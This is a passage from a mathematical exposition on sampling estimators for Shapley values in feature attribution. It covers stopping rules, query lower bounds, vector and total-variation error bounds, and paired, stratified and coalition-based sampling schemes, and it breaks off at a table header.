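Instead of fixing m from a worst case, we can estimate the variance during the run and stop when the interval is narrow enough. Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil supplied the tool in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (2009). Applied in both directions and to all n features of a monotone function, their inequality implies that with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate satisfies

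$$|\hat\varphi_i-\varphi_i|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma_i^2\ln(4n/\delta)}{m}}+\frac{7\ln(4n/\delta)}{3(m-1)},$$

where $\hat\sigma_i^2$ is the sample variance of feature i's contributions. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) calls the cost of replacing the true variance by an estimate relatively small. That depends on ε. For 20 features with value 0.05 and sample variances equal to the true ones, the bound reaches ε = 0.05 after about 830 orderings, against 343 with known variance and 1,337 from Hoeffding. At ε = 0.01 the three numbers are about 10,200, 6,800 and 33,400, and the price of not knowing the variance is much lower.

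This inequality holds for an m chosen in advance. It does not cover checking after every walk and stopping at the first success, because each check adds a chance of stopping at an inaccurate estimate. If the averages are normally distributed and someone computes a 95% interval at ten evenly spaced points in a run, the probability that at least one interval misses the true value is about 19%.

Stopping rules also tend to end sampling too early in runs with bad estimates. Suppose a feature has value 0.1 and sampling stops once 1.96 estimated standard errors come to 0.05 or less, with the first check after 10 walks. In 35% of runs, the feature has not been the pivot by then, so the estimated standard error is 0 and sampling stops with an estimate that is off by 0.1, twice the permitted error. Runs with too few pivots stop first because their estimated variance is smallest. With a fixed run of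 139 walks, the estimate would be off by more than 0.05 only about 5% of the time.

The simplest correction is to divide the failure probability δ equally among the planned checks. With this correction, adaptive stopping is worthwhile when ε and the values are small. For example, if the function is 1 when more than half of its 20 features are on, each feature has a value of 0.05. With ε = 0.05 and a check every 100 orderings, 13 checks fit below the 1,337 orderings required by Hoeffding's bound, so each check gets δ/13. The rule then stops at 1,200 or 1,300 orderings, which saves almost nothing. With ε = 0.01 and a check every 1,000 orderings, it stops at around 16,000 instead of 33,400.

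Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert built stopping rules on bounds of this type in *Empirical Bernstein Stopping*. *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) gives a version of the inequality that holds at all times simultaneously, and reports simulations in which the resulting algorithm clearly outperformed earlier stopping rules.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, construct confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that all contain the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. A user can therefore check the intervals after every ordering and stop at any time without losing this guarantee. In one example, seven people whose separate fares would be 1, 10, 40, 80, 130, 175 and 200 share a taxi. After 1,252 orderings, the intervals are narrow enough to identify the person with the highest Shapley value, which is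 81.8, compared with 56.8 for the next highest. Sampling isn't necessary here, because seven players have only 128 coalitions. The example also draws orderings without repetition, which helps because there are only 5,040 of them. With 20 features there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so the gain is negligible.

Other software uses simpler stopping criteria. *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023) processes orderings in batches and suggests using its running error estimate to decide when to stop. *SIM-Shapley* (2025), an iterative method related to KernelSHAP, compares the largest standard error with the spread of the current estimates. Such criteria help identify when more computation is unlikely to change the estimates much, but an ordinary standard error does not guarantee accuracy when it is also used to choose the stopping time.

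### Why 1/ε² is unavoidable

Better inequalities improve the constants, but for general f no method can avoid the factor ln(1/δ)/ε², even for one feature. We can show this by encoding a biased coin in f.

Suppose f has 50 features and is 0 on every coalition without feature i. When i joins a coalition S of 5 to 44 other features, the output is set by a coin toss, made once for each S and then fixed. When i joins a smaller or larger coalition, the output stays 0. The coin comes up 1 with probability either 1/2 + η or 1/2 − η, the same for every S. Feature i has 5 to 44 predecessors in 80% of orderings, and each of these sizes has at least 1.9 million coalitions, so the individual tosses average out. The Shapley value φ_i is therefore almost exactly 0.4 + 0.8η or 0.4 − 0.8η.

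If η is slightly more than 1.25ε, the two values are more than 2ε apart, so any estimate within ε determines the bias of the coin. Each query reveals at most one toss, and choosing queries based on earlier answers doesn't help, because all the unseen tosses have the same bias. In t tosses, the expected number of 1s differs by 2ηt between the two coins, while the standard deviation of the count is about √t/2, so t has to be of order 1/η². The probability of a misleading majority falls exponentially in tη², which gives the factor ln(1/δ). For ε = δ = 0.05, telling the coins apart takes about 170 tosses.

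Canetti, Even and Goldreich (1994), in *Lower Bounds for Sampling Algorithms for Estimating the Average*, published a proof of the corresponding result for the plain average of a Boolean function over all its inputs. They compare functions whose average is exactly 1/2 + ε with functions whose average is 1/2 − ε, and show that, for large enough n, an algorithm needs at least

$$\frac{1}{4\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{8e\sqrt{\pi}\,\delta}$$

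queries, provided that ε ≤ 1/8, δ ≤ 1/6 and the number of queries is at most $2^{n/2-2}$. The theorem covers algorithms that choose each query after seeing the previous answers, and a corollary extends the result to algorithms whose number of queries varies. It applies directly to the Banzhaf value: let f be 0 without feature i and equal to an arbitrary Boolean function of the other features with it, and feature i's Banzhaf value is that function's average. The Shapley value gives the smallest and largest coalitions too much weight for this to work unchanged, which is why the coins above are limited to the middle sizes.

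The bound is weak for moderate δ. It is negative, and therefore vacuous, until δ drops below about 0.026, and for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.001 it requires 326 queries. Its growth rate is more important, and sampling matches it. Goldreich's *A Sample of Samplers* surveys algorithms that estimate averages with only on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² queries, and *The Shapley Value in Database Management* (2024) gives the same order for the number of permutations needed to estimate one Shapley value. The constants still differ widely, from 170 tosses in the coin argument to the 5,904 queries that Hoeffding's inequality prescribes for one feature of a general f.

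The function with the hidden coins is not monotone, since a larger coalition may lose where a smaller one won. It becomes monotone if the coins decide only coalitions of a single size, with every smaller coalition losing and every larger one winning. But the coins then affect only one position in n, so the argument gives a lower bound of only order ln(1/δ)/(nε)² queries, and no bound once nε reaches 1/2. For 20 monotone features and ε = 0.05, nε is 1, so the argument does not rule out a method that needs fewer queries than sampling.

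## How large is the error of the whole set of values?

The bounds so far limit the error of each estimate separately. But the n estimates also form a list, and some uses depend on how far the whole list is from the list of true values. The usual measure is the Euclidean distance between the two, the vector error:

$$\|\hat\varphi-\varphi\|=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n(\hat\varphi_i-\varphi_i)^2}.$$

After the four walks through the lender's rule, the errors were +1/12, +1/12 and −1/6, so the vector error was $\sqrt{1/24}$, or about 0.20. Li and Yu (2024), in *One Sample Fits All*, call it standard to require that the vector error stay below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

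If the vector error is at most ε, so is the error of each value. The reverse doesn't hold, because n errors of size ε give a vector error of ε√n. With 20 features and ε = 0.05, the vector error can reach 0.22. This worst case is possible even though the errors must sum to zero, since half of them can be positive and half negative.

An auditor who only asks whether postcode matters has no use for the vector error. It becomes important when someone combines many values. Suppose ten of the 20 features concern money, and we add up their values to see how much of the decision they account for. If each estimate is within 0.05, the total could be off by 0.5. If the vector error is at most 0.05, the total for a group of k features is off by at most

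$$0.05\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n}},$$

which is 0.11 for k = 10. (The errors inside the group and outside it have opposite totals, and the vector error is smallest when each total is spread evenly over its features.) *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* guarantees only the largest error over all positions and channels of a grid. Anyone who adds up one channel over 100 positions could, as far as that guarantee goes, be off by 100 times as much.

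Comparing two explanations also requires the vector error. The estimated distance between two applicants' lists of values is off by at most the sum of the two vector errors. De and colleagues need such distances to recover a voting rule from its values.

### Estimate-Shapley and its query count

De and colleagues give a procedure called Estimate-Shapley (their Proposition 34) that guarantees a vector error of at most γ. It is permutation sampling without reuse of outputs. The proof requires each of the n estimates to be within γ/√n of the true value. The squared errors then sum to at most n · γ²/n = γ², so the vector error is at most γ.

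The number of orderings grows with the inverse square of the accuracy, so dividing the permitted error by √n multiplies the number of orderings by n. With outputs of 0 and 1 and a vector error of ε, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give

$$m\ge\frac{2n}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\quad\text{for any } f,\qquad m\ge\frac{n}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\quad\text{for monotone } f.$$

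(De and colleagues use outputs of −1 and +1, so their γ corresponds to ε = γ/2.) For n = 20 and ε = δ = 0.05, this comes to 106,954 orderings in general and 26,739 for a monotone function. Keeping each value within 0.05 took 5,348 orderings in general and 1,337 for a monotone function.

According to the proposition, the procedure makes on the order of n ln(n/δ)/γ² queries. But in the proof this is the number of orderings, and each ordering takes 2n queries, so the total is on the order of n² ln(n/δ)/γ², a factor of n more than stated. Reusing outputs reduces the queries per ordering from 2n to n + 1, which leaves the order of the total unchanged. The running time in the same proposition, which counts each query as one step, does include the factor n². The error does not affect the main theorems of De and colleagues, which state only that the running time is polynomial in n.

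*Reconstructing weighted voting schemes from partial information about their power indices* (Bennett, De and colleagues, 2020) has the same mismatch. Its Proposition 5.16 restates the procedure for monotone weighted votes, with the same query count and nearly the same proof. The stated guarantee also differs from the proven one. The proposition bounds the sum of squared errors by γ, while the proof bounds the vector error by γ and hence the sum of squares by γ², which is a stronger bound when γ is below 1. A year earlier, Jia and colleagues had published the right count, order n ln n permutations and order n² ln n evaluations, for the value of training data.

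### What a walk contributes to the error

The union bound treats the n errors as if they could all be large at once. A direct calculation of the average squared vector error avoids this. Let X be the list of n marginal contributions in one random walk. Each entry is −1, 0 or 1, so its square is 1 if that feature changes the output and 0 otherwise. The squares therefore sum to A, the number of output changes per walk. The estimates are averages over m independent walks, so

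$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat\varphi-\varphi\|^2=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\mathbb{E}[X_i^2]-\varphi_i^2\big)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[A]-\|\varphi\|^2}{m},$$

where ‖φ‖² is the sum of the squared Shapley values. The contributions within a walk depend on one another, but this makes no difference here, because the formula never multiplies the contributions of two different features.

For the lender's rule, every walk has one output change and ‖φ‖² is 4/9 + 1/36 + 1/36 = 1/2, so the expected squared error is 1/(2m). The version with debt has three output changes in one ordering and one in each of the other five, so E[A] = 4/3. Since ‖φ‖² is 5/6, the expected squared error is again 1/(2m).

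With more features, the differences between functions become large. The table covers five functions of 20 features:

| Function | E[A] | ‖φ‖² | Expected squared vector error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature decides alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 when more than half are on | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95/m |
| 1 when features "for" outnumber features "against" (ten of each) | 4.68 | 1.09 | 3.58/m |
| Every output set once by a coin toss | about 10 | near 0 | about 10/m |
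| Parity: 1 when an odd number are on | 20 | 0 | 20/m |

The output of a non-constant monotone function changes exactly once per walk, so the expected squared error of the estimated values is (1 − ‖φ‖²)/m, which is at most 1/m. The values sum to 1, so ‖φ‖² is at least 1/n, and it equals 1/n when all features have the same value. The second row therefore shows the largest expected squared error for monotone functions of 20 features.

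Parity is at the other extreme. Every feature changes the output when it joins, so A = n in every walk. A feature contributes 1 if an even number of features precede it and −1 if an odd number do. For even n, these contributions average to 0 over all orderings, so every Shapley value is 0 and the expected squared error is n/m. For odd n, each Shapley value is 1/n and the expected squared error is (n − 1/n)/m. With the same number of walks, the typical vector error for parity on 20 features is about 4.6 times that for the majority rule in the second row.

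The third row is a scorecard with ten features that count in an applicant's favour and ten that count against. Each feature can push the output in only one direction, so Hoeffding's inequality prescribes the same 1,337 orderings for the individual values as it does for a monotone function. But the lead of "for" over "against" moves up and down along a walk and returns to 0 at the end, and the output changes each time the lead passes between 0 and 1. On average this happens

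$$\frac{4^{10}}{\binom{20}{10}}-1\approx4.68$$

times. The expected squared vector error is nearly four times that of the majority rule, although the two functions have the same guarantee for each value.

A user rarely knows E[A] or ‖φ‖² in advance, but complete walks reveal both. If $\bar A$ is the average number of output changes in the sample, then

$$\frac{\bar A-\|\hat\varphi\|^2}{m-1}$$

is an unbiased estimate of the expected squared vector error. The denominator is m − 1 because sampling error makes $\|\hat\varphi\|^2$ slightly too large on average. In the four walks through the lender's rule, $\bar A$ was 1 and the estimates were 3/4, 1/4 and 0. The formula gives (1 − 5/8)/3 = 1/8, which happens to equal the true expectation, 1/(2 · 4). The actual squared error was 1/24, so those four walks were luckier than most.

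### Removing the logarithm

By Markov's inequality, the probability that the vector error reaches ε is at most the expected squared error divided by ε². For a monotone function this is at most 1/(mε²), so m = 1/(δε²) orderings are enough to keep the probability at or below δ. With ε = δ = 0.05 that is 8,000 orderings, less than a third of the 26,739 from the union bound, and m doesn't depend on the number of features. But m grows in proportion to 1/δ, reaching 400,000 at δ = 0.001 with the same ε.

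Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, trace the ln n in earlier analyses to the union bound and replace it with an inequality for the vector as a whole. They use it mainly to analyse a sampling algorithm of their own, but it applies to walks too. Let $Y_1,\dots,Y_m$ be independent random vectors with the same distribution and mean zero. Suppose their average squared length is at most σ² and their length never exceeds b. Then, by their Theorem 2.1, for every ε between 0 and 3σ²/b,

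$$\Pr\left(\left\|\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^mY_k\right\|\ge\varepsilon\right)\le2\exp\left(-\frac{m\varepsilon^2}{4\sigma^2}\right).$$

The bound does not depend on the number of coordinates. The simplest case that shows why is the squared length of the sum, which is the sum of the inner products of all pairs $Y_j$ and $Y_k$. If j and k differ, the two vectors are independent with mean zero, so their inner product averages to zero, and only the m squared lengths remain. The proof, which builds on a 1995 result of Yurinsky, extends this to all even powers of the length. Any product in which one of the vectors occurs exactly once averages to zero, and the lengths of the vectors bound all the other products. The rest of the proof is much like that of Hoeffding's inequality, using an exponential and Markov's inequality.

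To apply the theorem, let $Y_k$ be the contributions in the kth walk minus the true values. For a monotone function, the average squared length is 1 − ‖φ‖², so we can take σ² = 1. If feature i is the pivot, the squared length is 1 − 2φ_i + ‖φ‖², which is at most 2, so b = √2. The condition on ε is then ε ≤ 3/√2 ≈ 2.12. It never gets in the way, because the vector error of a monotone function can't exceed √2 in the first place. The requirement becomes

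$$m\ge\frac{4}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac2\delta,$$

which is 5,903 orderings for ε = δ = 0.05, against 26,739 from the union bound. At δ = 0.001 it is 12,162.

Even this number is about twice what the proof requires, because Li and colleagues simplify the bound near the end. They have the exponent $-m\varepsilon^2/(2\sigma^2+2b\varepsilon/3)$ and use the condition on ε to replace the second term of the denominator with 2σ². Here ε is far below its limit, so that term is much smaller than 2σ², and the unsimplified version needs only 3,021 orderings. The true requirement is lower still. By the normal approximation, about 600 orderings suffice if all 20 features have equal values, and about 800 if three features share all the credit equally.

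For a general f, A can be as large as n. We can take σ² = n and b = 2√n, so the condition is ε ≤ 1.5√n and the requirement is

$$m\ge\frac{4n}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac2\delta.$$

With 20 features this gives 118,045 orderings, more than the 106,954 from the union bound, because the constant is twice as large and outweighs the smaller logarithm. The theorem gives the lower number only when n is above 2/δ, which is 40 here. The unsimplified version gives 59,462 orderings. At 19 new queries per ordering, that is still about 1.13 million queries, while enumerating all the coalitions takes 1.05 million and gives the exact values.

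### Which functions meet the stated query count?

These bounds show when Estimate-Shapley achieves its stated count of order n ln(n/δ)/ε² queries. For monotone functions, order ln(1/δ)/ε² orderings suffice, and each takes at most n + 1 queries, so the total is of order n ln(1/δ)/ε². Bennett and colleagues' claim about monotone weighted votes is therefore correct, although their proof does not establish it. Binary search for the pivot needs far fewer queries, of order ln n · ln(1/δ)/ε².

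For general functions, no sharper analysis of permutation sampling can rescue the claim, because the expected squared error for parity is exactly n/m when n is even. Take 1,000 features and ε = δ = 0.05, and read the stated count with the constant from the union bound, as $2n\ln(2n/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. That allows about 8.5 million queries, enough for roughly 8,470 walks, and the typical vector error for parity is then √(1,000/8,470) ≈ 0.34, nearly seven times the target. Getting it down to 0.05 would take 400,000 walks and 400 million queries. (A different procedure can meet the count: Li and Yu do so for all functions with bounded outputs by coalition sampling, which estimates all the values from separately drawn coalitions.)

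Parity is an extreme case, and few trained models are likely to resemble it. The relevant quantity is E[A]. If E[A] = 5, for example, and ε meets the condition of the theorem, permutation sampling needs at most about five times as many orderings as for a monotone function, regardless of the number of features.

### When the credit is spread thin

The same 5,903 orderings suffice for 20 features or 20,000, but with many features, an estimate can meet the target vector error of 0.05 and still miss most of the total value. Suppose a monotone function has 1,000 features, each with a value of 0.001. An estimate of 0 for every feature has a vector error of √(1,000 · 0.001²) ≈ 0.032, so it meets the target without any queries. In the election with a judge and 999 other voters, an estimate of 0.1 for the judge and 0 for everyone else has a vector error of about 0.028, although it leaves out 90% of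 the power.

Waggoner (2014) points out in *$\ell_p$ Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions* that if no outcome of a probability distribution has probability above ε², the list of probabilities has Euclidean length at most ε. The Shapley values of a monotone function form a probability distribution, since each is the probability that a feature is pivotal. With ε = 0.05, the guarantee may give almost no information about how features with values below ε² = 0.0025 share their credit.

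The total variation distance doesn't have this blind spot. It is half the sum of the absolute errors:

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^n|\hat\varphi_i-\varphi_i|.$$

The errors sum to zero, so the overestimates and the underestimates have the same total size. The total variation distance equals this total, which is the amount of credit given to the wrong features. In the four walks through the lender's rule, it was 1/6, which should have gone to the guarantor but went to the income and the home.

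Ushioda and colleagues prove that for a weighted vote, this distance is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

$$m\ge\frac{n\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 20 features and ε = δ = 0.05, that comes to 3,372 orderings. Like their bound for single values, this one holds for every non-constant monotone function.

The proof uses the multinomial distribution of the pivot counts. For any fixed group of features, the probability that a walk's pivot belongs to the group is the sum of the group's Shapley values, and the walks are independent. By Hoeffding's inequality, the group's estimated total exceeds its true total by ε or more with probability at most $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. The total variation distance equals this excess for the group of all features whose estimates are too high. That group depends on the sampled walks, so the proof applies the union bound to all $2^n$ groups.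 Setting $2^ne^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$ equal to δ gives the formula.

With 3,372 orderings, there is therefore at least a 95% probability that the totals for all 1,048,576 possible groups of the 20 features are simultaneously within 0.05 of their true values. With 5,903 orderings, the vector error guarantee still allowed a group of ten to be off by 0.11. But total variation isn't the stricter measure in every respect. If all the misplaced credit goes from one feature to another, the vector error is √2 times the total variation distance. Using the total variation guarantee to get the vector error below 0.05 would take 6,744 orderings.

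For large n, the three bounds for monotone functions diverge (again with ε = δ = 0.05):

| Features | Vector error, union bound | Vector error, vector inequality | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26,739 | 5,903 | 3,372 |
| 100 | 165,881 | 5,903 | 14,463 |
| 1,000 | 2,119,327 | 5,903 | 139,229 |

The growth in the last column is not an artifact of the proof. By the normal approximation, when 20 features have equal values, it takes about 1,210 orderings for the average total variation distance to fall to 0.05, and this number is roughly proportional to n. This is consistent with Waggoner's results for learning a distribution from samples, where order 1/ε² samples are necessary and sufficient for Euclidean distance, whatever the number of outcomes, and order n/ε² for total variation. These limits apply to methods that use only the samples, so an algorithm that chooses its own coalitions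 might do better.

The multinomial argument relies on the function being monotone, which keeps each group's total for a walk at or below 1. In a walk through parity on 20 features, ten features change the output from 0 to 1. A group may consist of exactly these ten, and its total for the walk is then 10.

Known symmetries among the features reduce the number of orderings needed. When Ushioda and colleagues share the credit from each ordering among the heaviest players, n in the total variation bound becomes the number of distinct weights. In their example, the 27 members of the Council of the European Union had only nine different weights, so the bound for ε = δ = 0.05 falls from 4,343 orderings to 1,847. The reduction was larger in their simulations, where plain sampling needed 25 to 48 times as many orderings to reach the same average error for the three Council members they report. However,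 sharing the credit made each ordering take about five times as long to process.

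## Can other sampling schemes do it with fewer queries?

Permutation sampling wastes queries because it draws orderings independently and uses each output along a walk in only two contributions. An estimator can instead use orderings that complement each other, or replace walks with separately drawn coalitions, each of which updates all n estimates.

### An ordering and its reverse

The simplest change is to follow each random ordering with its reverse, which keeps the average unbiased. The features that come before i in the first ordering come after it in the second, so small coalitions are paired with large ones.

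*Shapley Values: Paired-Sampling Approximations* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) proves that a single ordering and its reverse give the exact Shapley values if no interaction involves more than two features. (The SHAP manual had stated this without a proof.) The payoff is then a constant, plus an amount $a_i$ for each feature that is on and $b_{ij}$ for each pair that is on together. When feature i joins, it adds $a_i$ and the $b_{ij}$ of every feature j already present. Each j precedes i in exactly one of the two orderings, so i's average contribution is $a_i$ plus half the sum of its $b_{ij}$. This is i's Shapley value, because the Shapley value splits each $b_{ij}$ equally between the two features.

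Very few functions with a yes/no output meet this condition. The lender's rule fails it because $x_1x_2+x_1x_3-x_1x_2x_3$ contains a product of three features. By a theorem of Nisan and Szegedy, a Boolean function with no interaction among three or more features depends on at most four features, and 16 queries would cover every combination of their values. Exactness therefore matters mainly for outputs that are scores or probabilities.

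Pairs can still reduce the error. For the lender's rule, the three possible pairs of orderings give the estimates (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (1, 0, 0). The expected squared vector error is 1/6, compared with 1/4 for two independent walks.

The gain from pairing each walk with its reverse depends on how f's output for a coalition relates to its output for the complement. For parity on 20 features, the worst case for independent walks, every contribution changes sign in the reversed walk, so one pair gives the exact answer of 0. For the rule that returns 1 when more than half of 20 features are on, each walk has one pivot, the feature that switches the output to 1. Reversing the walk makes a neighbouring feature the pivot, and the expected squared error is only 5% lower than with the same number of independent walks. With 21 features, the pivot is the middle feature in both directions,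 so the reversed walk adds no information and the same accuracy takes twice as many queries as with independent walks. This happens for every f whose output flips when all the features flip.

### Covering every position

In a random ordering, feature i is equally likely to be in any of the n positions. Stratified sampling estimates i's average contribution separately for each position, then averages the n results. If every position gets the same number of samples, the variance can't exceed that of independent draws, because differences between positions no longer contribute to it.

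In the lender's rule, income contributes 0 when it comes first and 1 otherwise, so one sample per position gives its exact value. The home contributes 0 when it comes first or last. When it comes second, it contributes 1 after income and 0 after the guarantor. With m samples, the variance of the estimate for the home falls from 5/(36m) to 3/(36m).

Sampling the uncertain positions more often does better still. *Relation-Stratified Sampling for Shapley Values Estimation in Relational Databases* (2025) describes the standard rule, Neyman allocation, which makes the number of samples in each group proportional to the group's standard deviation. For the home, this assigns every sample to the second position and reduces the variance to 1/(36m). The standard deviations aren't known beforehand, so adaptive versions estimate them during sampling.

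The drawback is that n features and n positions make n² groups, each of which needs its own samples. Mann and Shapley's cycling scheme balances positions with fewer queries. It rotates one random ordering through all n starting points, so that each feature occupies each position once. With 20 features this takes 380 new queries, and the estimate is exact for any function that depends only on how many features are on.

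### Evenly spread orderings

Numerical analysts often replace random points with points that cover a space evenly. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to orderings. An ordering of n features corresponds to a point on a sphere in n − 1 dimensions, and its reverse to the opposite point. The paper's orthogonal method draws n − 1 random directions at right angles to each other and converts each direction and its opposite into an ordering. For 20 features this produces 38 orderings that are far apart, each uniformly random on its own. Another method maps a Sobol sequence, a standard list of evenly spread points, onto the sphere. Two more, kernel herding and sequential Bayesian quadrature, choose each new ordering to differ as much as possible from the earlier ones.

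They first compared existing methods on boosted decision trees for six datasets with 8 to 107 features, where they could compute the exact values. Reversed pairs did better than independent orderings, stratification and sampling from Owen's integral on all six. Stratification could not run on the two largest datasets because it needs at least 2n² samples.

The orthogonal method beat reversed pairs on all six datasets once the sample was large enough, but the Sobol method did worse than reversed pairs on four. Herding and quadrature did well on two datasets with 8 and 10 features but did worse than reversed pairs on the two largest. Mitchell and colleagues also tested the methods on an image classifier, using eight photographs divided into 256 tiles each. The Sobol method had the lowest error on all eight, and the other new methods did not clearly improve on reversed pairs.

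They also measured how unevenly each set of orderings covers the space, which doesn't depend on the payoff. For any payoff, the error is at most this unevenness multiplied by a measure of how irregular the payoff is. For 1,000 orderings of 10 features, the unevenness was 0.027 for reversed pairs, 0.022 for the orthogonal method, 0.018 for Sobol and 0.013 for herding. With 200 features, the range narrowed to 0.023–0.027, and herding took four minutes to choose its orderings. The possible saving in queries therefore shrinks as the number of features grows.

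These experiments used continuous scores, which change more gradually than a yes-or-no decision. None of the schemes can use fewer queries than the lower bound for a general f. If hidden coin tosses set the outputs, spreading the orderings evenly does not reduce the number of queries needed to estimate the coin's bias.

### One query, n updates

Larger savings come from abandoning marginal contributions. In the formula for φ_i, each output f(S) appears once, with a plus sign if S contains i and a minus sign if it does not. Collecting the weights, as *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026) does, gives

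$$\varphi_i=\frac{f(\text{all on})-f(\text{all off})}{n}+\sum_{0<|S|<n}c_i(S)\,f(S),$$

where, for a coalition of size k,

$$c_i(S)=\frac{1}{k\binom nk}\ \text{ if } i\in S,\qquad c_i(S)=-\frac{1}{(n-k)\binom nk}\ \text{ if } i\notin S.$$

Every output therefore carries information about every feature. An estimator of the sum draws a size k with probability $q_k$ and then a random coalition of that size. If the coalition wins, the estimator adds $1/(kq_k)$ to each member's total and subtracts $1/((n-k)q_k)$ from each non-member's total. Dividing each total by the number of coalitions drawn gives an unbiased estimate of the sum for each of the n features.

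De and colleagues choose the sizes so that the updates become especially simple. Let $\Lambda=2(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{n-1})$, which is roughly 2 ln n, and take

$$q_k=\frac1\Lambda\left(\frac1k+\frac1{n-k}\right).$$

Their Lemma 8, converted to outputs of 0 and 1, then reads

$$\varphi_i=\frac{f(\text{all on})-f(\text{all off})}{n}+\Lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(S)\left(x_i-\frac{|S|}{n}\right)\right],$$

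where $x_i$ is 1 if i is in S and 0 otherwise. A feature earns credit for belonging to winning coalitions more often than their size alone would explain. For the lender's rule, Λ = 3 and the six coalitions of one or two features are equally likely. Two of them win, {1,2} and {1,3}. Income belongs to both, so its value is 1/3 + 3 · (2/6) · (1/3) = 2/3. The home belongs to one, so its value is 1/3 + 3 · (1/6) · (1/3 − 2/3) = 1/6.

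The n updates from a query sum to 0, so the estimates always have the correct total, as they do with walks.

### How many coalitions are enough?

We can replace f(S) by f(S) − 1/2 without changing any expected value, because $x_i-|S|/n$ averages to 0. Each update to feature i is then $\Lambda(f(S)-\tfrac12)(x_i-|S|/n)$, which lies between −Λ/2 and Λ/2. Using Hoeffding's inequality alone, we would need about Λ² ln(2n/δ)/(2ε²) queries, or around 67,000 for 20 features and ε = δ = 0.05.

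Most updates are much smaller than the maximum, however. By Proposition 10 of De and colleagues, two given features are on opposite sides of a random coalition, one inside and one outside, with probability only 2/Λ. A coalition of size k separates k(n − k) pairs, so the average of k(n − k) is n(n − 1)/Λ. The squares of $x_i-k/n$ over all features sum to k(n − k)/n, and by symmetry each feature has the same expected share. Hence

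$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(x_i-\frac{|S|}{n}\right)^2\right]=\frac{n-1}{n\Lambda},$$

and the variance of an update is at most $\tfrac{\Lambda^2}{4}\cdot\tfrac{n-1}{n\Lambda}<\tfrac\Lambda4$. An update differs from its mean by at most Λ. Bernstein's inequality and the union bound then put all n estimates within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

$$\frac{\Lambda}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac12+\frac{2\varepsilon}{3}\right)\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

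queries. This is of order ln n · ln(n/δ)/ε², while walks through a general f take order n ln(n/δ)/ε².

For 20 features and ε = δ = 0.05, coalition sampling takes 10,121 queries, including the two end points, while complete walks take 101,614. For 1,000 features, coalition sampling takes about 34,000 queries and complete walks about 8.5 million. For monotone functions, searching each walk for its pivot takes fewer queries than either method, with 6,687 for 20 features and about 21,000 for 1,000.

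### Three routes to the same distribution

Jia and colleagues reached the same sizes from another direction in 2019. They took their idea from group testing, in which a laboratory pools many samples and tests the pool. Their algorithm queries random coalitions and estimates the difference between every two features' values from

$$\varphi_i-\varphi_j=\Lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(S)(x_i-x_j)\big].$$

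It then looks for n values that agree with all the estimated differences and have the right sum. This step is unnecessary, because averaging the equation over all j turns $x_j$ into |S|/n and gives Lemma 8. The paper's query count for a vector error of ε is of order n(ln n)² for fixed ε and δ, compared with n² ln n for walks.

KernelSHAP arrives at the distribution through regression. It looks for the n numbers whose sums best match the outputs of coalitions, by minimising

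$$\sum_{0<|S|<n}\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}\Big(f(S)-f(\text{all off})-\sum_{j\in S}\varphi_j\Big)^2$$

under the condition that the values add up to f(all on) − f(all off). With all coalitions included, the solution is the list of Shapley values. The usual algorithm samples coalitions with probability proportional to the weights, which makes size k as likely as it is in Lemma 8, and solves the regression on the sample.

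The sampled regression is not strictly unbiased, since a sample may fail to determine a solution. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that its errors are approximately normal in large samples and shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, which had been an open question. Li and colleagues show that an unbiased version reduces to averaging the updates above, after subtracting a multiple of the coalition's size from each output.

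*Approximating the Shapley Value Without Marginal Contributions* (Kolpaczki et al., 2024) introduces SVARM, which estimates each Shapley value as the difference between two weighted averages of the function's output, one over coalitions that contain the feature and one over coalitions that don't. Evaluating one coalition can update the averages of many features. A stratified version keeps separate averages for each coalition size.

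### The best coalition sizes

Drawing uniformly from all coalitions is the worst choice of $q_k$ here. Almost all coalitions are of middling size, but the Shapley value gives each size equal weight, so the rare small and large coalitions produce very large updates. For 20 features, uniform sampling needs about 950 times as many queries as the best distribution to reach the same accuracy. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* uses uniformly drawn coalitions to give several methods the same data, and rightly limits its conclusions to that estimator.

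Li and colleagues derive the best distribution for the vector error. Leaving out the output, the n updates from a coalition of size k have a squared length of $n/(q_k^2\,k(n-k))$. Averaging over the sizes gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{n}{q_k\,k(n-k)}\ \ge\ nD,\qquad D=\left(\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{\sqrt{k(n-k)}}\right)^2,$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with equality only if $q_k$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{k(n-k)}$. As n grows, the sum inside the brackets approaches the integral of $1/\sqrt{t(1-t)}$ from 0 to 1, which is π, so D approaches π². Under the best distribution, all coalitions produce updates of the same length.

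Leverage SHAP, the method of Musco and Witter, makes every size equally likely. The best distribution is the geometric mean of theirs and KernelSHAP's. This table compares the three for a single feature, with 1/2 subtracted from each output:

| Probability of size k | Mean squared update, n = 20 | Mean squared update, n = 1,000 | Largest update, n = 20 | Largest update, n = 1,000 |
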